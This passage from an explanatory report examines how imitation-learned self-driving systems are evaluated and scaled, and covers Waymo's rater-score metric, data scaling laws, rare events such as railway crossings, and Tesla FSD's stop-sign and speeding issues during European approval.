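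A new plan gets its score from the rated paths it resembles. After three seconds it may be up to 1 metre to the side of a rated path and 4 metres ahead or behind, and after five seconds up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These limits apply at 11 metres per second (about 25 miles per hour) or more, and shrink to half for a car that is barely moving. Within them, the plan gets the rated path's full score s. Outside them, it gets

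s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the distance from the rated path divided by the limit, sideways or lengthways, whichever is greater. The calculation takes the best result from the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises anything below 4 to 4. Waymo ranks entries by the average over the 11 types of situation.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and its plan runs 1.5 metres to the left of a path rated 10, with no other rated path nearby. At three seconds r is 1.5, so the plan gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. At five seconds the plan is within the limit and gets 10. The rater score is the average of the two, about 6.6.

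The raters never see the plan itself, so the score still measures distance, but from paths that people have approved. This solves the problem of the fallen branch if the rated paths include both ways round it. It doesn't solve the problem of the cyclist, because at 12 metres per second a plan that passes 0.9 metres closer to the cyclist than the best path does still gets the full 10. A sensible manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated paths gets 4, the same score as a crash.

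### How far the two measures agree

Xu and colleagues compared rater scores with displacement errors for 19 systems and found only a mild correlation. A system called WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, about 2.8 metres over five seconds, but a lower rater score than most. Another, HMVLM, had a larger error than many others but a rater score near the top.

The two measures agree better among the ten systems in Sun, Li and colleagues' November table. With FROST-Drive excluded, no system's rank differs by more than two places between the two measures. FROST-Drive has by far the largest displacement error, 3.57 metres, but a middling rater score of 7.86.

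Some of this agreement may come from how researchers measure displacement. *FROST-Drive* (2026) defines it on this dataset as the distance from the highest-rated path rather than the recorded one. Where that definition applies, both measures compare a plan with paths that people rated, so we can learn little about the recorded driver from their agreement.

*Poutine* (2025) gives more direct evidence by reporting the rater score of the path the recorded car took, which is 8.13 out of 10 on the validation clips. A policy with no displacement error would therefore lose nearly two points. Some of that loss may come from driving the raters thought poor and some from good driving that resembled none of the three rated paths, but the average doesn't show how much comes from each.

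The best systems now score about the same as the recorded car. Poutine's base model reached 8.12 on the same clips. On the hidden test clips, the highest published score is Seo and Joa's 8.135, from October 2026, followed by GGDriver's 8.110. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

### What a rater can judge from a clip

Waymo's raters see camera images, a map, the marked positions of other road users and the whole 20-second clip, including what happened after the decision. From these, they can usually tell whether a path runs a red light, crosses into the wrong lane or goes through the place where a pedestrian was about to walk.

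People judging a recorded clip also know what happened next, which the driver did not. If a child at the kerb stayed there, slowing down may look like needless braking, but the driver couldn't know that the child would stay. The clip doesn't show how others would have reacted if the car had driven differently, such as whether the van behind would have stopped in time if the car had braked harder.

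The scale also includes decisions that no rater makes. A path whose only fault is a near miss loses two points and gets 8, and so does a path with both needless braking and slow progress. Whoever wrote the scale decided that these are equally bad, which economists would call judgement.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked people whether planned paths in 151 of Waymo's clips added a danger that the recorded path did not have. They judged that the researchers' own version of Poutine did so in 65 per cent of clips and a planner called RAP in 51 per cent, even though Poutine had the lower displacement error (2.44 metres against 2.62). Even among plans in the top band of rater scores, 40 per cent added a danger. In one clip the recorded car gave way to a cyclist, but neither the plan nor the path that raters had scored 10 did so.

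The annotators were told to count any plausible added risk, including future risk, so these figures are not crash rates. Their answers depended on training. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed on 79 per cent of the clips. The other two were less consistent and found it hard to tell how a car would move by looking at a path drawn on an image. Two of the researchers had also struggled until they saw more worked examples. Some disagreements were about whether a road was one-way, and others arose because an annotator who hadn't zoomed in missed a small swerve towards traffic cones.

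Comparing two paths was quick, taking around five to seven seconds per clip. But the recorded path is the standard, so the comparison can't reveal a fault that the plan shares with it. If the driver rolled through a stop sign and the plan does the same, the plan adds no danger relative to the recording.

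## How well copied driving carries over to new places and rare events

A driving network soon has to drive on roads that are not in its recordings. Many resemble streets that the recordings cover well, but others are in a city or country with different signs and driving habits. Sometimes an ordinary street has something on it that few recordings show, such as a train about to cross. More data can help in all these cases, but the evidence that it does is weakest for rare events, where a mistake may do the most harm.

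### More of the same roads

When researchers train the same network on larger and larger datasets, the error often falls along a power law,

E = k · D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data, and k and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law, and use it to estimate how much more data they need.

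Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked for one in about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving, some of the team working at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained networks on sets of 10,000 demonstrations and upwards, and compared the networks' plans with 1,300 recorded drives. The displacement error followed

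Y = 0.6833 · X^(−0.188)

where X is the number of demonstrations and Y is the error on a normalised scale. To halve the error, the data has to grow by a factor m for which m^(−0.188) = ½, so

m = 2^(1/0.188) ≈ 40

Doubling the data cuts the error by only 12 per cent. If the curve continued beyond 4 million demonstrations, halving the error again would take 160 million demonstrations, or 1.2 million hours of driving, and halving it once more would take 48 million hours. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's customers drive 500 years a day, which is 1.2 million hours about every seven hours. A large carmaker is therefore unlikely to run out of driving to record, though it would have to store the recordings and train on them.

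Lower prediction error is also useful only if the car drives better. Zheng and colleagues had their networks drive in 100 reconstructed scenes and scored them on safety, efficiency, rule-following, comfort and navigation. Efficiency and navigation kept improving with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but their progress slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Rule-following improved unevenly, perhaps because the training loss doesn't directly reward it. The researchers suspect that once a plan is close to the driver's, bringing it even closer rarely makes it safer. However, they had not matched the simulated scenes to the recorded ones, so some of the difference may come from the scenes.

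### A floor under the error

At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on ten datasets, from 16 hours up to 8,192, each twice as large as the one before. The driving came from more than ten countries, and the test drives came from different areas than the training drives. The network planned three seconds ahead from one forward camera image, a manoeuvre command and the car's own motion. A power law with a constant added fitted its error best:

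E = 1.358 · D^(−0.396) + 0.543

Here D is the amount of data in hours, and E is the error at the end of the plan, scaled to be about 1 with 16 hours of data. The constant is the error that would remain with unlimited data. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.581, so unlimited data would reduce it by only another 7 per cent.

Even small gains eventually require much more data. Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. These estimates are probably too low, because when the team fitted the curve only to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would give an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

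Some of the error floor comes from the network. A version with 31.5 million weights instead of 18.4 million needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's best result. Some of the floor may come from the drivers, since one person brakes a little earlier than another in the same scene and no network can predict that difference exactly. The formula that Zheng's team fitted has no floor, but their error may not have fallen close enough to one to reveal it. Halving the error again could take 40 times the data or be impossible, depending on which formula holds beyond the measured range.

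Researchers at Waymo used much more driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, had 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's safety drivers with the software switched off. Their 84 models took in a map, the traffic lights and the tracks of other road users rather than camera images, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The team enlarged the model and the dataset together, so they related the loss to C, the amount of computation used in training:

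L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

with b below zero. Again the fit was much better with a constant, L∞. The researchers don't know whether it reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the study, such as the size of the dataset or the details missing from the model's input.

Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how best to use extra computation. With ten times as much, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, and so was trained on far more data for its size. They suggest that a driving model needs the extra data to learn less common manoeuvres.

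### Does the driving improve too?

In the NVIDIA study, Naumann and colleagues tested their networks on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic and measured how far the car got before it left the road. The distance grew with up to 256 hours of training data and then levelled off at about a kilometre, although predictions kept improving up to 8,192 hours. Neither enlarging the part of the network that plans the path nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator's helped.

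The researchers blame this partly on compounding error and recommend adding examples of recovery. An older NVIDIA result supports this view. Bojarski's network, which learned recovery from its side cameras, drove ten miles of real motorway after training on about 72 hours of examples. A real road and a simulated one are hard to compare, but 8,000 hours of good lane-keeping may teach a network less than a few dozen hours that show how to return to the lane.

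In the Waymo study, by contrast, failures fell steadily as training computation rose. Baniodeh and colleagues measured this by briefly retraining their models to drive one car along a given route and running them in 30-second simulations. They point out that most earlier work compared systems of different designs, while they changed only the scale. That difference doesn't explain the NVIDIA plateau, which appeared within a single design.

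A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled significantly farther or less far than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure resemblance to the driver, which the training improves, so a car that sensibly waited longer than the driver would count as failing. The combined count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, again found that performance levelled off as training data grew. They trained cloned policies on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data, leaving out scenes with traffic lights, and let them drive in a simulator. With more data, the policies collided less, left the road less often and made more progress towards their goals, up to about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. Beyond that, the results changed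 little.

The researchers tested what the policies had learned by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from a network's internal values where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the networks got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but shortly before a near-collision, the dangerous vehicle still showed up in the internal values too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, so they were partly relying on traffic that didn't matter. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a wrong internal prediction, the planned path usually became safer. This means the networks could use a good forecast of the other car, but ordinary driving had given them few chances to learn to make one in dangerous situations.

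Du (2022), in the Delft master's thesis *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, already warned that imitation planners can stop learning from normal traffic. In Codevilla's simulator, extra hours of training data even made the driving worse. Models that generate driving video seem to have more room to improve. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that results from over 200 training runs were used to predict the loss of a model with 9 billion weights to within 3.6 per cent, and concludes that 5,500 hours is not yet the limit for such models. Better video could make better simulators, but the study did not test whether any car drove better.

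### New cities and countries

A car that moves from Britain to the United States has to drive on the other side of the road, read different signs and handle right turns on red. Most of driving stays the same, including keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians. If a network has learned these shared skills in a general form, it should need only enough local driving to learn the differences.

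Wayve has published the most about moving a driving system to a new country. Its system learned to drive in Britain. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought it close to its British performance in cities and on motorways. Adding 500 hours to 30,000 would lower the error by about 0.3 per cent on the curve from Zheng's team. The large effect of so few hours in a new country suggests that the choice of driving matters more than the total amount. According to Automotive World, Wayve also found that training on British, American and German driving together improved performance in every region more than training on local data did.

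Wayve reported similar results in Japan. UKTN (2025) reports that the system completed its first drives there on the first day, and that a month of local data doubled its score on the company's internal metric. For Germany, Wayve announced a "3X uptick" in tests without local training, but that figure means little unless we know how well the system drove before.

Wayve's largest test covered 90 cities in 90 days with one model and no retraining along the way. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), Wayve's report on the test, says that the cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under supervision, half of them in dense urban areas. The cities were less new to the model than the title suggests. Wayve's own test cars had never driven in 62 per cent of them, but only 14 per cent, about 13 cities, were missing from the training data. For another 47 per cent, Wayve had a small amount of driving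 data from carmakers or other fleets. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which has invested in Wayve, now says the company has driven in over 500 cities "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning for the city.

These reports make it likely that a network trained in a few countries can drive reasonably well in others, but they don't show how safely. A safety driver sat in the car, and the 90-city account gives hours and cities but not how often that driver had to take over, which is the number a carmaker or regulator would most want.

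### Tesla's European tests

Tesla's submission to European regulators contains more countable results. In Study 6, engineering drivers supervised FSD for over 793,000 miles in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". In Study 7, cars drove fixed routes in six cities and faced over 230,000 scenario tests, each an encounter with a particular traffic light, roundabout, crossing or similar feature. They passed more than 99 per cent, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

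No collisions in 793,000 miles is good, but it leaves a wide range of possible collision rates. If collisions happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of getting through the test without one is

e^(−793,000 · r)

This is still 5 per cent when r is one in 265,000 miles, so the result can't rule out a rate slightly below that. It provides almost no evidence about the rate of deaths, which are much rarer than collisions. The rate also describes the software and a trained driver together. If the software steered towards a cyclist and the driver braked in time, no collision would be counted.

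Even a 99 per cent pass rate can mean regular failures if a car meets the feature often. FSD passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. At that rate, a commuter who goes through four roundabouts a day would see a failure about every three weeks. Most would presumably be minor, such as a missed indicator, and the supervising driver is there to deal with the rest.

The studies also measure transfer less directly than the Wayve figures do. The more European driving Tesla had added to the training, the less the studies show about how well copied American driving works in Europe.

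Independent researchers have criticised Tesla's safety statistics, though their objections concern American figures rather than Studies 6 and 7. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Tesla had referred the Dutch vehicle authority to published statistics that included this claim. The researchers objected that Tesla compared crashes in which its own airbags went off with national statistics that include milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features. One of its estimates assumed that Teslas running FSD would replace every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles.

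Tesla's submission avoids some of these faults by comparing Teslas with Teslas. Tesla reports that in North America, cars using FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But the trips may differ, since drivers choose when to switch FSD on. The Dutch authority approved the system in April 2026 after about 18 months of its own testing, and concluded that it can improve road safety when drivers use it correctly.

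### Once in a million miles

A larger dataset or a wider choice of countries helps little with an event that hardly ever happens. For an event that a car encounters once every million miles on average, the table gives the expected number of examples in a random sample of driving as large as each of three collections.

| Driving | Miles | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|---|
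| The NVIDIA study | about 250,000 | 0.25 | 78 per cent |
| The Waymo study | 5.6 million | 5.6 | 0.4 per cent |
| All driving with FSD switched on in 2025 | nearly 2 billion | nearly 2,000 | practically zero |

A fleet the size of Tesla's would therefore encounter the event often enough. But the event would be just as rare within the fleet's data, because driving a thousand times as far also records a thousand times as much of everything else. At 30 miles per hour, a million miles takes about 33,000 hours, or 12 million ten-second clips, one of which shows the event. If a network's loss on that clip were 100 times its usual loss, the average loss would rise by 100 in 12 million, or 0.0008 per cent. Training to lower the average would therefore do almost nothing to teach the network the event, and its average test score would barely change if it failed to learn it.

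Rare events matter because there are so many kinds of them. People in the field call these events the *long tail*. If a thousand kinds each occur once in a million miles, a car meets one about every thousand miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will come across about ten, probably all different.

Developers can look for clips of rare events and use them more often in training, which works when the events are only moderately rare. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of scene that their network handled badly and added examples of them while keeping the whole training set at 2 million. For a kind of lane change near a side road, going from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the displacement error by a third. For joining a main road from a side road, going from 643 to 2,569 cut it by about a quarter. According to their scaling law, cutting the average error by a third through volume alone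 would take about eight times as much data, or some 15 million extra demonstrations instead of 17,000. Finding those 17,000 would mean searching nearly 7 million clips if such lane changes are equally common elsewhere, but searching a clip takes far less computation than training on it.

An event that happens once in a million miles is harder to train for. To make it one in every thousand training clips, a developer would have to oversample it by a factor of 12,000, and would first have to know what to search for. Tesla searches for moments when its model and the driver disagree. This can find events that nobody thought of, but it can also pick up drivers' mistakes.

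Some rare situations don't need their own examples, because they combine familiar parts. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from training: steering round an obstacle at motorway speed, and queuing to turn at a junction. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network planned worse in these scenes than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap nearly closed, and on the motorway its plans were even closer to the driver's than in some of the familiar scenes. Its training included fast driving and steering round things slowly, and it could apparently combine the two, though this was only tested open-loop.

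Developers can also create rare events in simulation. Du took recorded city traffic and replaced the cars nearest the learner with simulated drivers, each either cautious or aggressive. A program searched the 2^M possible combinations, where M is the number of replaced cars, for the one that produced the most crashes and near misses. Du then expanded the training data with examples of the desired response. The resulting planner outperformed Urban Driver, an established planner, while using less than a thirtieth of the training resources. However, the simulated cars could only change speed along paths that real cars had taken, so the method can produce a driver who refuses to let anyone merge, but not cargo falling off a lorry.

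### Railway crossings

Railway crossings are common, but few drives include one with a train coming. Tesla's FSD has repeatedly failed at these crossings. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers described such problems to NBC News, which found seven more videos going back to June 2023. One of the six, Italo Frigoli of Texas, had to brake hard to avoid a collision. Newser's *Drivers Report Problems With Teslas, Railroad Crossings* (2025) reports that the software again failed to respond to a coming train when NBC went along for another test.

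Fortune (2025) reports that a safety monitor in Austin had to stop a Tesla robotaxi that July as a locomotive approached. A train struck a Tesla in Pennsylvania the same year. In March 2026, a car using FSD drove through a lowered crossing arm near West Covina, California, at 23 miles per hour, and in April an owner in Texas described a similar incident in which the car narrowly escaped a train. Electrek (2026) lists these cases and says NBC found more than 40 reports on social media.

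The problem persisted in August. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car running version 14.3.7, the latest at the time, that failed to stop at an active rail crossing. In the driver's video, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), the warning lights were flashing, the horn was audible and the train was already in view. The car approached at about 9 miles per hour, slowed briefly, and then tried to cross until the driver braked.

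The news reports can't establish whether Tesla's training data has too few trains in it, because they are based on videos and drivers' accounts rather than on the training examples, and none traces a particular failure to a gap in the data. Tesla says the training clips include critical situations that most drivers will never encounter.

Another possible explanation is that most recorded drivers at a crossing drive over it, because no train is coming. As with the stop signs, collecting more clips of crossings wouldn't change the proportions, so the developer would have to select clips with flashing lights. Sound may matter too. A reader commenting on Electrek's August story asked whether self-driving systems listen for train horns and sirens. If they don't, recordings of drivers who stopped for a horn leave out the reason they stopped. But the lights and the train were both visible in the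 August case, so missing sound can't be the whole explanation.

The videos also don't give a failure rate, since people don't post the crossings where the car stopped properly. They do show that the failure has lasted through three years of new versions and billions of miles. The American road safety regulator has confirmed that it raised the failures at crossings with Tesla. Electrek reports that the regulator's wider investigation of FSD's traffic violations now covers about 2.9 million cars and is one step short of a formal demand for a recall.

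### Borrowing knowledge from text and images

A person who has never seen a train cross a road still knows to stop for one. Many developers hope to give cars the same advantage by starting with a vision-language model, which has been trained on huge amounts of text and pictures that include railway crossings, fallen mattresses and escaped horses. They then train it further on recorded driving. The model would only have to learn how to drive from the recordings, since it would already have learned what things are and how they behave.

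Some evidence supports a weaker version of this. Codevilla's networks drove better and more consistently when they started from weights trained on labelled photographs, but the tests involved ordinary simulated traffic. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) adds a different source of general knowledge by also training its model to predict what the cameras will show next, which gives the model much more to learn from each recording than the driver's path alone. The paper reports that this makes additional driving data more useful. That finding concerns the scaling law, or how average performance improves with more data, and a better average can hide a failure that occurs once in a million miles.

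Results on rare events are mixed. Poutine, which is built on a vision-language model, matched the recorded car's rater score on Waymo's unusual scenes, but most plans from a reproduced version added some danger. Alpamayo 1.5 did better in simulation when it reasoned in words before planning, but the gain could be due to chance. These systems also differ from their rivals in much more than what they learned before they were trained to drive.

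A cleaner experiment would follow the design Zheng's team used for motorway obstacles. Researchers would remove every clip of an approaching train from the driving data and train two copies of a network on the rest, one starting from a vision-language model and one from scratch. They would then have both drive up to a crossing with flashing lights. The test would have to be closed-loop, because a model may be able to explain what the lights mean and still drive on, as nearly every driver did in the remaining recordings of crossings.

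## When the recorded drivers break the rules

If 95 per cent of the recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 5 per cent stop completely, the network that predicts them best gives rolling through a probability of 0.95. A car that picks its actions according to these probabilities rolls through 95 per cent of the time, and a car that always takes the most likely action never stops. Training the network to predict speed with squared error doesn't help either. If the rolling drivers cross the line at 8 km/h, the prediction with the lowest error is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 km/h, so the car rolls through every time, slightly more slowly than most drivers.

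More recordings make the prediction more exact, but not more lawful. If p is the true share of drivers who roll through and n is the number of recordings, the share in the recordings typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 recordings and 0.2 with 10,000. As recordings are added, the estimate gets closer to 95 per cent, and a car that matched that rate would break the law at 19 out of 20 stop signs.

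A policy that rolls through stop signs may be copying human drivers perfectly, whereas compounding error and causal confusion make a policy drive worse than the people it learned from. Developers can change what the policy copies by choosing which clips to train on, but full stops are so rare that making them 99 per cent of the examples would mean discarding nearly all the data, keeping only about one in 1,900 of the clips that show rolling stops.

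### Rolling stops

American regulators first dealt with rolling stops in a feature that engineers had written as a rule rather than trained. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose FSD software let them roll through some stop signs. The car could cross at up to 5.6 miles per hour if every road into the junction had a stop sign and a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considered that failing to stop makes a crash more likely. Tesla knew of no crashes due to the feature and removed it with a software update.

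That was easy because engineers could find the rule that caused the behaviour and switch it off. A network that has learned from recordings to roll through stops contains no such rule, so its developers have to change the training or override the network's output.

Tesla ran into this problem when it moved to a trained network. Walter Isaacson writes in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that more than 95 per cent of people creep through stop signs. The exact share depends on how slow a car must be to count as stopped, but if it is anywhere near that high, it helps explain why Musk said Tesla had to train its system specially to obey the signs.

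Tesla's FSD still has some trouble with stop signs. On its fixed routes in six European cities, Tesla counted a failure whenever the safety driver had to take over. FSD failed at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or 7 per cent. Of 24 kinds of road feature, only bus lanes that the car had to keep out of had a higher failure rate, and the difference was slight. People often ignore both stop signs and bus lanes, so it is plausible that FSD learned these failures by imitating them. But the count would also include cases where the car failed to detect the sign.

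### Asking for permission to speed

FSD doesn't comply with UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance systems in Europe, so Tesla asked regulators for five exemptions. Exemption Request 5 would let FSD raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it has detected.

Tesla supported this request with an analysis it calls Study 8, which used 708 randomly selected moments from the driving of its European test cars. In each, the car was on a city street or a motorway-type road, with at least one other vehicle travelling the same way ahead or behind. The software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, and the car was already exceeding that limit. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one.

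After Tesla left out traffic moving below 25 km/h, 680 samples remained. FSD was slightly faster than the median in 12 of them (1.8 per cent), and it was not faster than the fastest vehicle in any of those 12.

This supports only the claim that when FSD speeds in traffic, it seldom goes faster than the cars around it. It can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when it was speeding. It also doesn't cover empty roads.

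The test is also easy to pass. A car following another in a single lane can't go faster than it for long. If the software detects only the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's speed is both the median and the fastest, and FSD will nearly always be at or below it. On a street with a 30 km/h limit where the other cars are doing 40, 44 and 48, a Tesla doing 44 would pass.

Tesla presents the function partly as a correction for speed limits that the software gets wrong. A car that detects a 50 km/h limit on a 90 km/h road will hold up traffic. But the speed of other cars is poor evidence of the legal limit. When they all exceed the detected limit, either the software is wrong or the drivers are speeding, and Study 8 doesn't distinguish between the two.

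Tesla also applies two standards in the same document. It says the network learned from "high quality and safe driving", but defends the network's speed by comparing it with that of other drivers on the road. Tesla does have better examples for the network to learn from, because trained operators drove nearly 2 million miles in Europe to supply what it calls Golden Manual data. If they kept to the speed limit, and if their driving had enough weight in the training, the network should have learned to do the same.

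### The Dutch approval

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets one member state approve a new technology provisionally, for its own roads, before the EU as a whole decides. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD this way on 10 April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). In its approval statement, RDW stressed that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

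The basis for the decision soon came into question. On 15 June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had given its disputed safety statistics to Swedish as well as Dutch regulators. The next day, the Dutch minister explained the approval to parliament. RDW's later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a different comparison, between test cars running FSD in Europe and recent Teslas without it. RDW's experts reviewed Tesla's statistics, and RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Its testing took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads.

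RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", and that Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly. This record is reassuring about serious crashes but provides little evidence about speeding, because a car that drives too fast down a quiet street usually causes no incident.

Other regulators were less comfortable. Five days after the approval, Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote of being "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed FSD to speed, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* (2026) explains the two functions at issue. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic. Speed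 Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, which at that time could be as much as 50 per cent. (American owners instead choose among driving modes that run from Sloth to Mad Max.)

### The tests in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested a Tesla with FSD on the kinds of street where speed matters most to people outside the car. The tests covered about 400 kilometres over three days in July, according to *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

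*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026), published on 24 September, reports that FSD broke the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h sections it drove in the Brussels region. It averaged 44 km/h in those sections, and more when traffic flowed freely. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42 per cent of cases.

Driving 14 km/h too fast makes a car much more dangerous to pedestrians. Suppose a child runs out, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops after 13.3 metres. From 44 km/h, it travels 12.2 metres before it starts to brake, and at 13.3 metres it is still doing nearly 42 km/h. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

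FSD also failed to recognise cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, and repeatedly tried to overtake them. Copying may have contributed, because a network trained largely on American driving learns from many examples of drivers passing a cyclist when there was room, and few, if any, of drivers staying behind because the street's legal status required it.

Around pedestrians and cyclists in general, however, the group found the car cautious and courteous, often giving way before it had to. An advocacy group would have little reason to invent this, which makes the rest of its account more believable, although three days with one system is a small test. One would expect this mix of courtesy and speeding from a system that copies ordinary drivers, since many of them give way to pedestrians and also drive well over the speed limit.

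According to Claims Journal, RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and Xavier Lesenne, spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

### From 50 per cent to 10

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, went further than the Belgian group. On 29 September, ETSC (2026) called on the European Commission and the member states to reject two of FSD's speed functions, and argued that Speed Offset breaches UN and EU rules. According to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), Germany offered to vote for approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the offset to 10 per cent.

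*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested. Drivers can now add at most 10 per cent to the speed limit, down from 50. IT之家 adds that the setting now resets to zero every time the car starts, and that the other speed functions are off by default. In Europe, the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

By then ten EU countries had approved the system for their own roads, most recently Latvia. Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing 65 per cent of the population. National approval doesn't determine how a country will vote. Italy supports EU-wide approval though it hasn't approved the system at home, and Estonia, which had approved it, was still undecided in June. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that if the member states reject EU-wide approval, the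 Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

The vote was expected on 6 October but has not taken place. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval.

### How much of the speeding is copied?

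A car may exceed the speed limit because it copies drivers who do, because it is using the wrong limit, or because its owner has set it to. The remedy depends on the cause. Tesla has to retrain a network that has learned to speed, while a wrong limit may need better maps or better reading of signs. If the cause is the owner's setting, Tesla can cap it overnight.

The owner's setting may not explain the average speed that johanna.be measured. A 50 per cent margin on a 30 km/h limit allows 45 km/h, which is almost exactly that average, but the match may be a coincidence because the group also found that the car displayed the wrong limit in the great majority of the 30 km/h zones. In many of them it recognised the 30 sign and then displayed a limit of 50.

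The table gives the highest speed, in km/h, that the offset permits on a street with a true limit of 30.

| Limit the software works with | No offset | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 75 |

November's change cuts how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 15 km/h to 3 km/h, provided the software has the correct limit. If the software wrongly uses a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, the car can still travel at 50 even when the driver sets no offset. The change met governments' objection, but it may do little about the speeding that johanna.be recorded.

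Zone limits are harder for software than a single sign because they apply to every street until another sign ends them. The car must keep applying the limit after turning a corner, when no sign is in view. Limits that change with the time of day also cause trouble. The University of Queensland (2026) team found that FSD struggled with school zones in a 100-day road trial.

The car could still have been imitating people. A network learns how fast people drive on streets of a certain width and shape, and a broad, straight street in a 30 zone may look like the streets where the drivers it learned from drove at 44. The car averaged 44 while it displayed a limit of 50, so it wasn't simply driving at the displayed limit, but bends, crossings and slower cars would also have lowered its average. Its higher speed in free-flowing traffic fits every explanation, because a queue slows any car.

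A fairly simple experiment could tell the causes apart. Testers would set the offset to zero, turn off Contextual Max Speed and drive down an empty 30 km/h street many times, noting the displayed limit. If the car did 44 while the screen showed 30, it would have learned to speed from human drivers. If it sped only when the screen showed 50, the wrong limit would be the cause. Repeating the drives in traffic would show how much other cars affect its speed. Until someone does this, wrong limits seem the most likely main cause in Brussels, with imitation a possible contributor.

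### Should a car keep up with traffic?

The best case for matching traffic comes from motorways. Suppose that a road carries k vehicles per kilometre in the car's direction, spread evenly, and that their speeds u vary. A car travelling at speed v then overtakes others, or others overtake it, at an average rate of

k · E|u − v|

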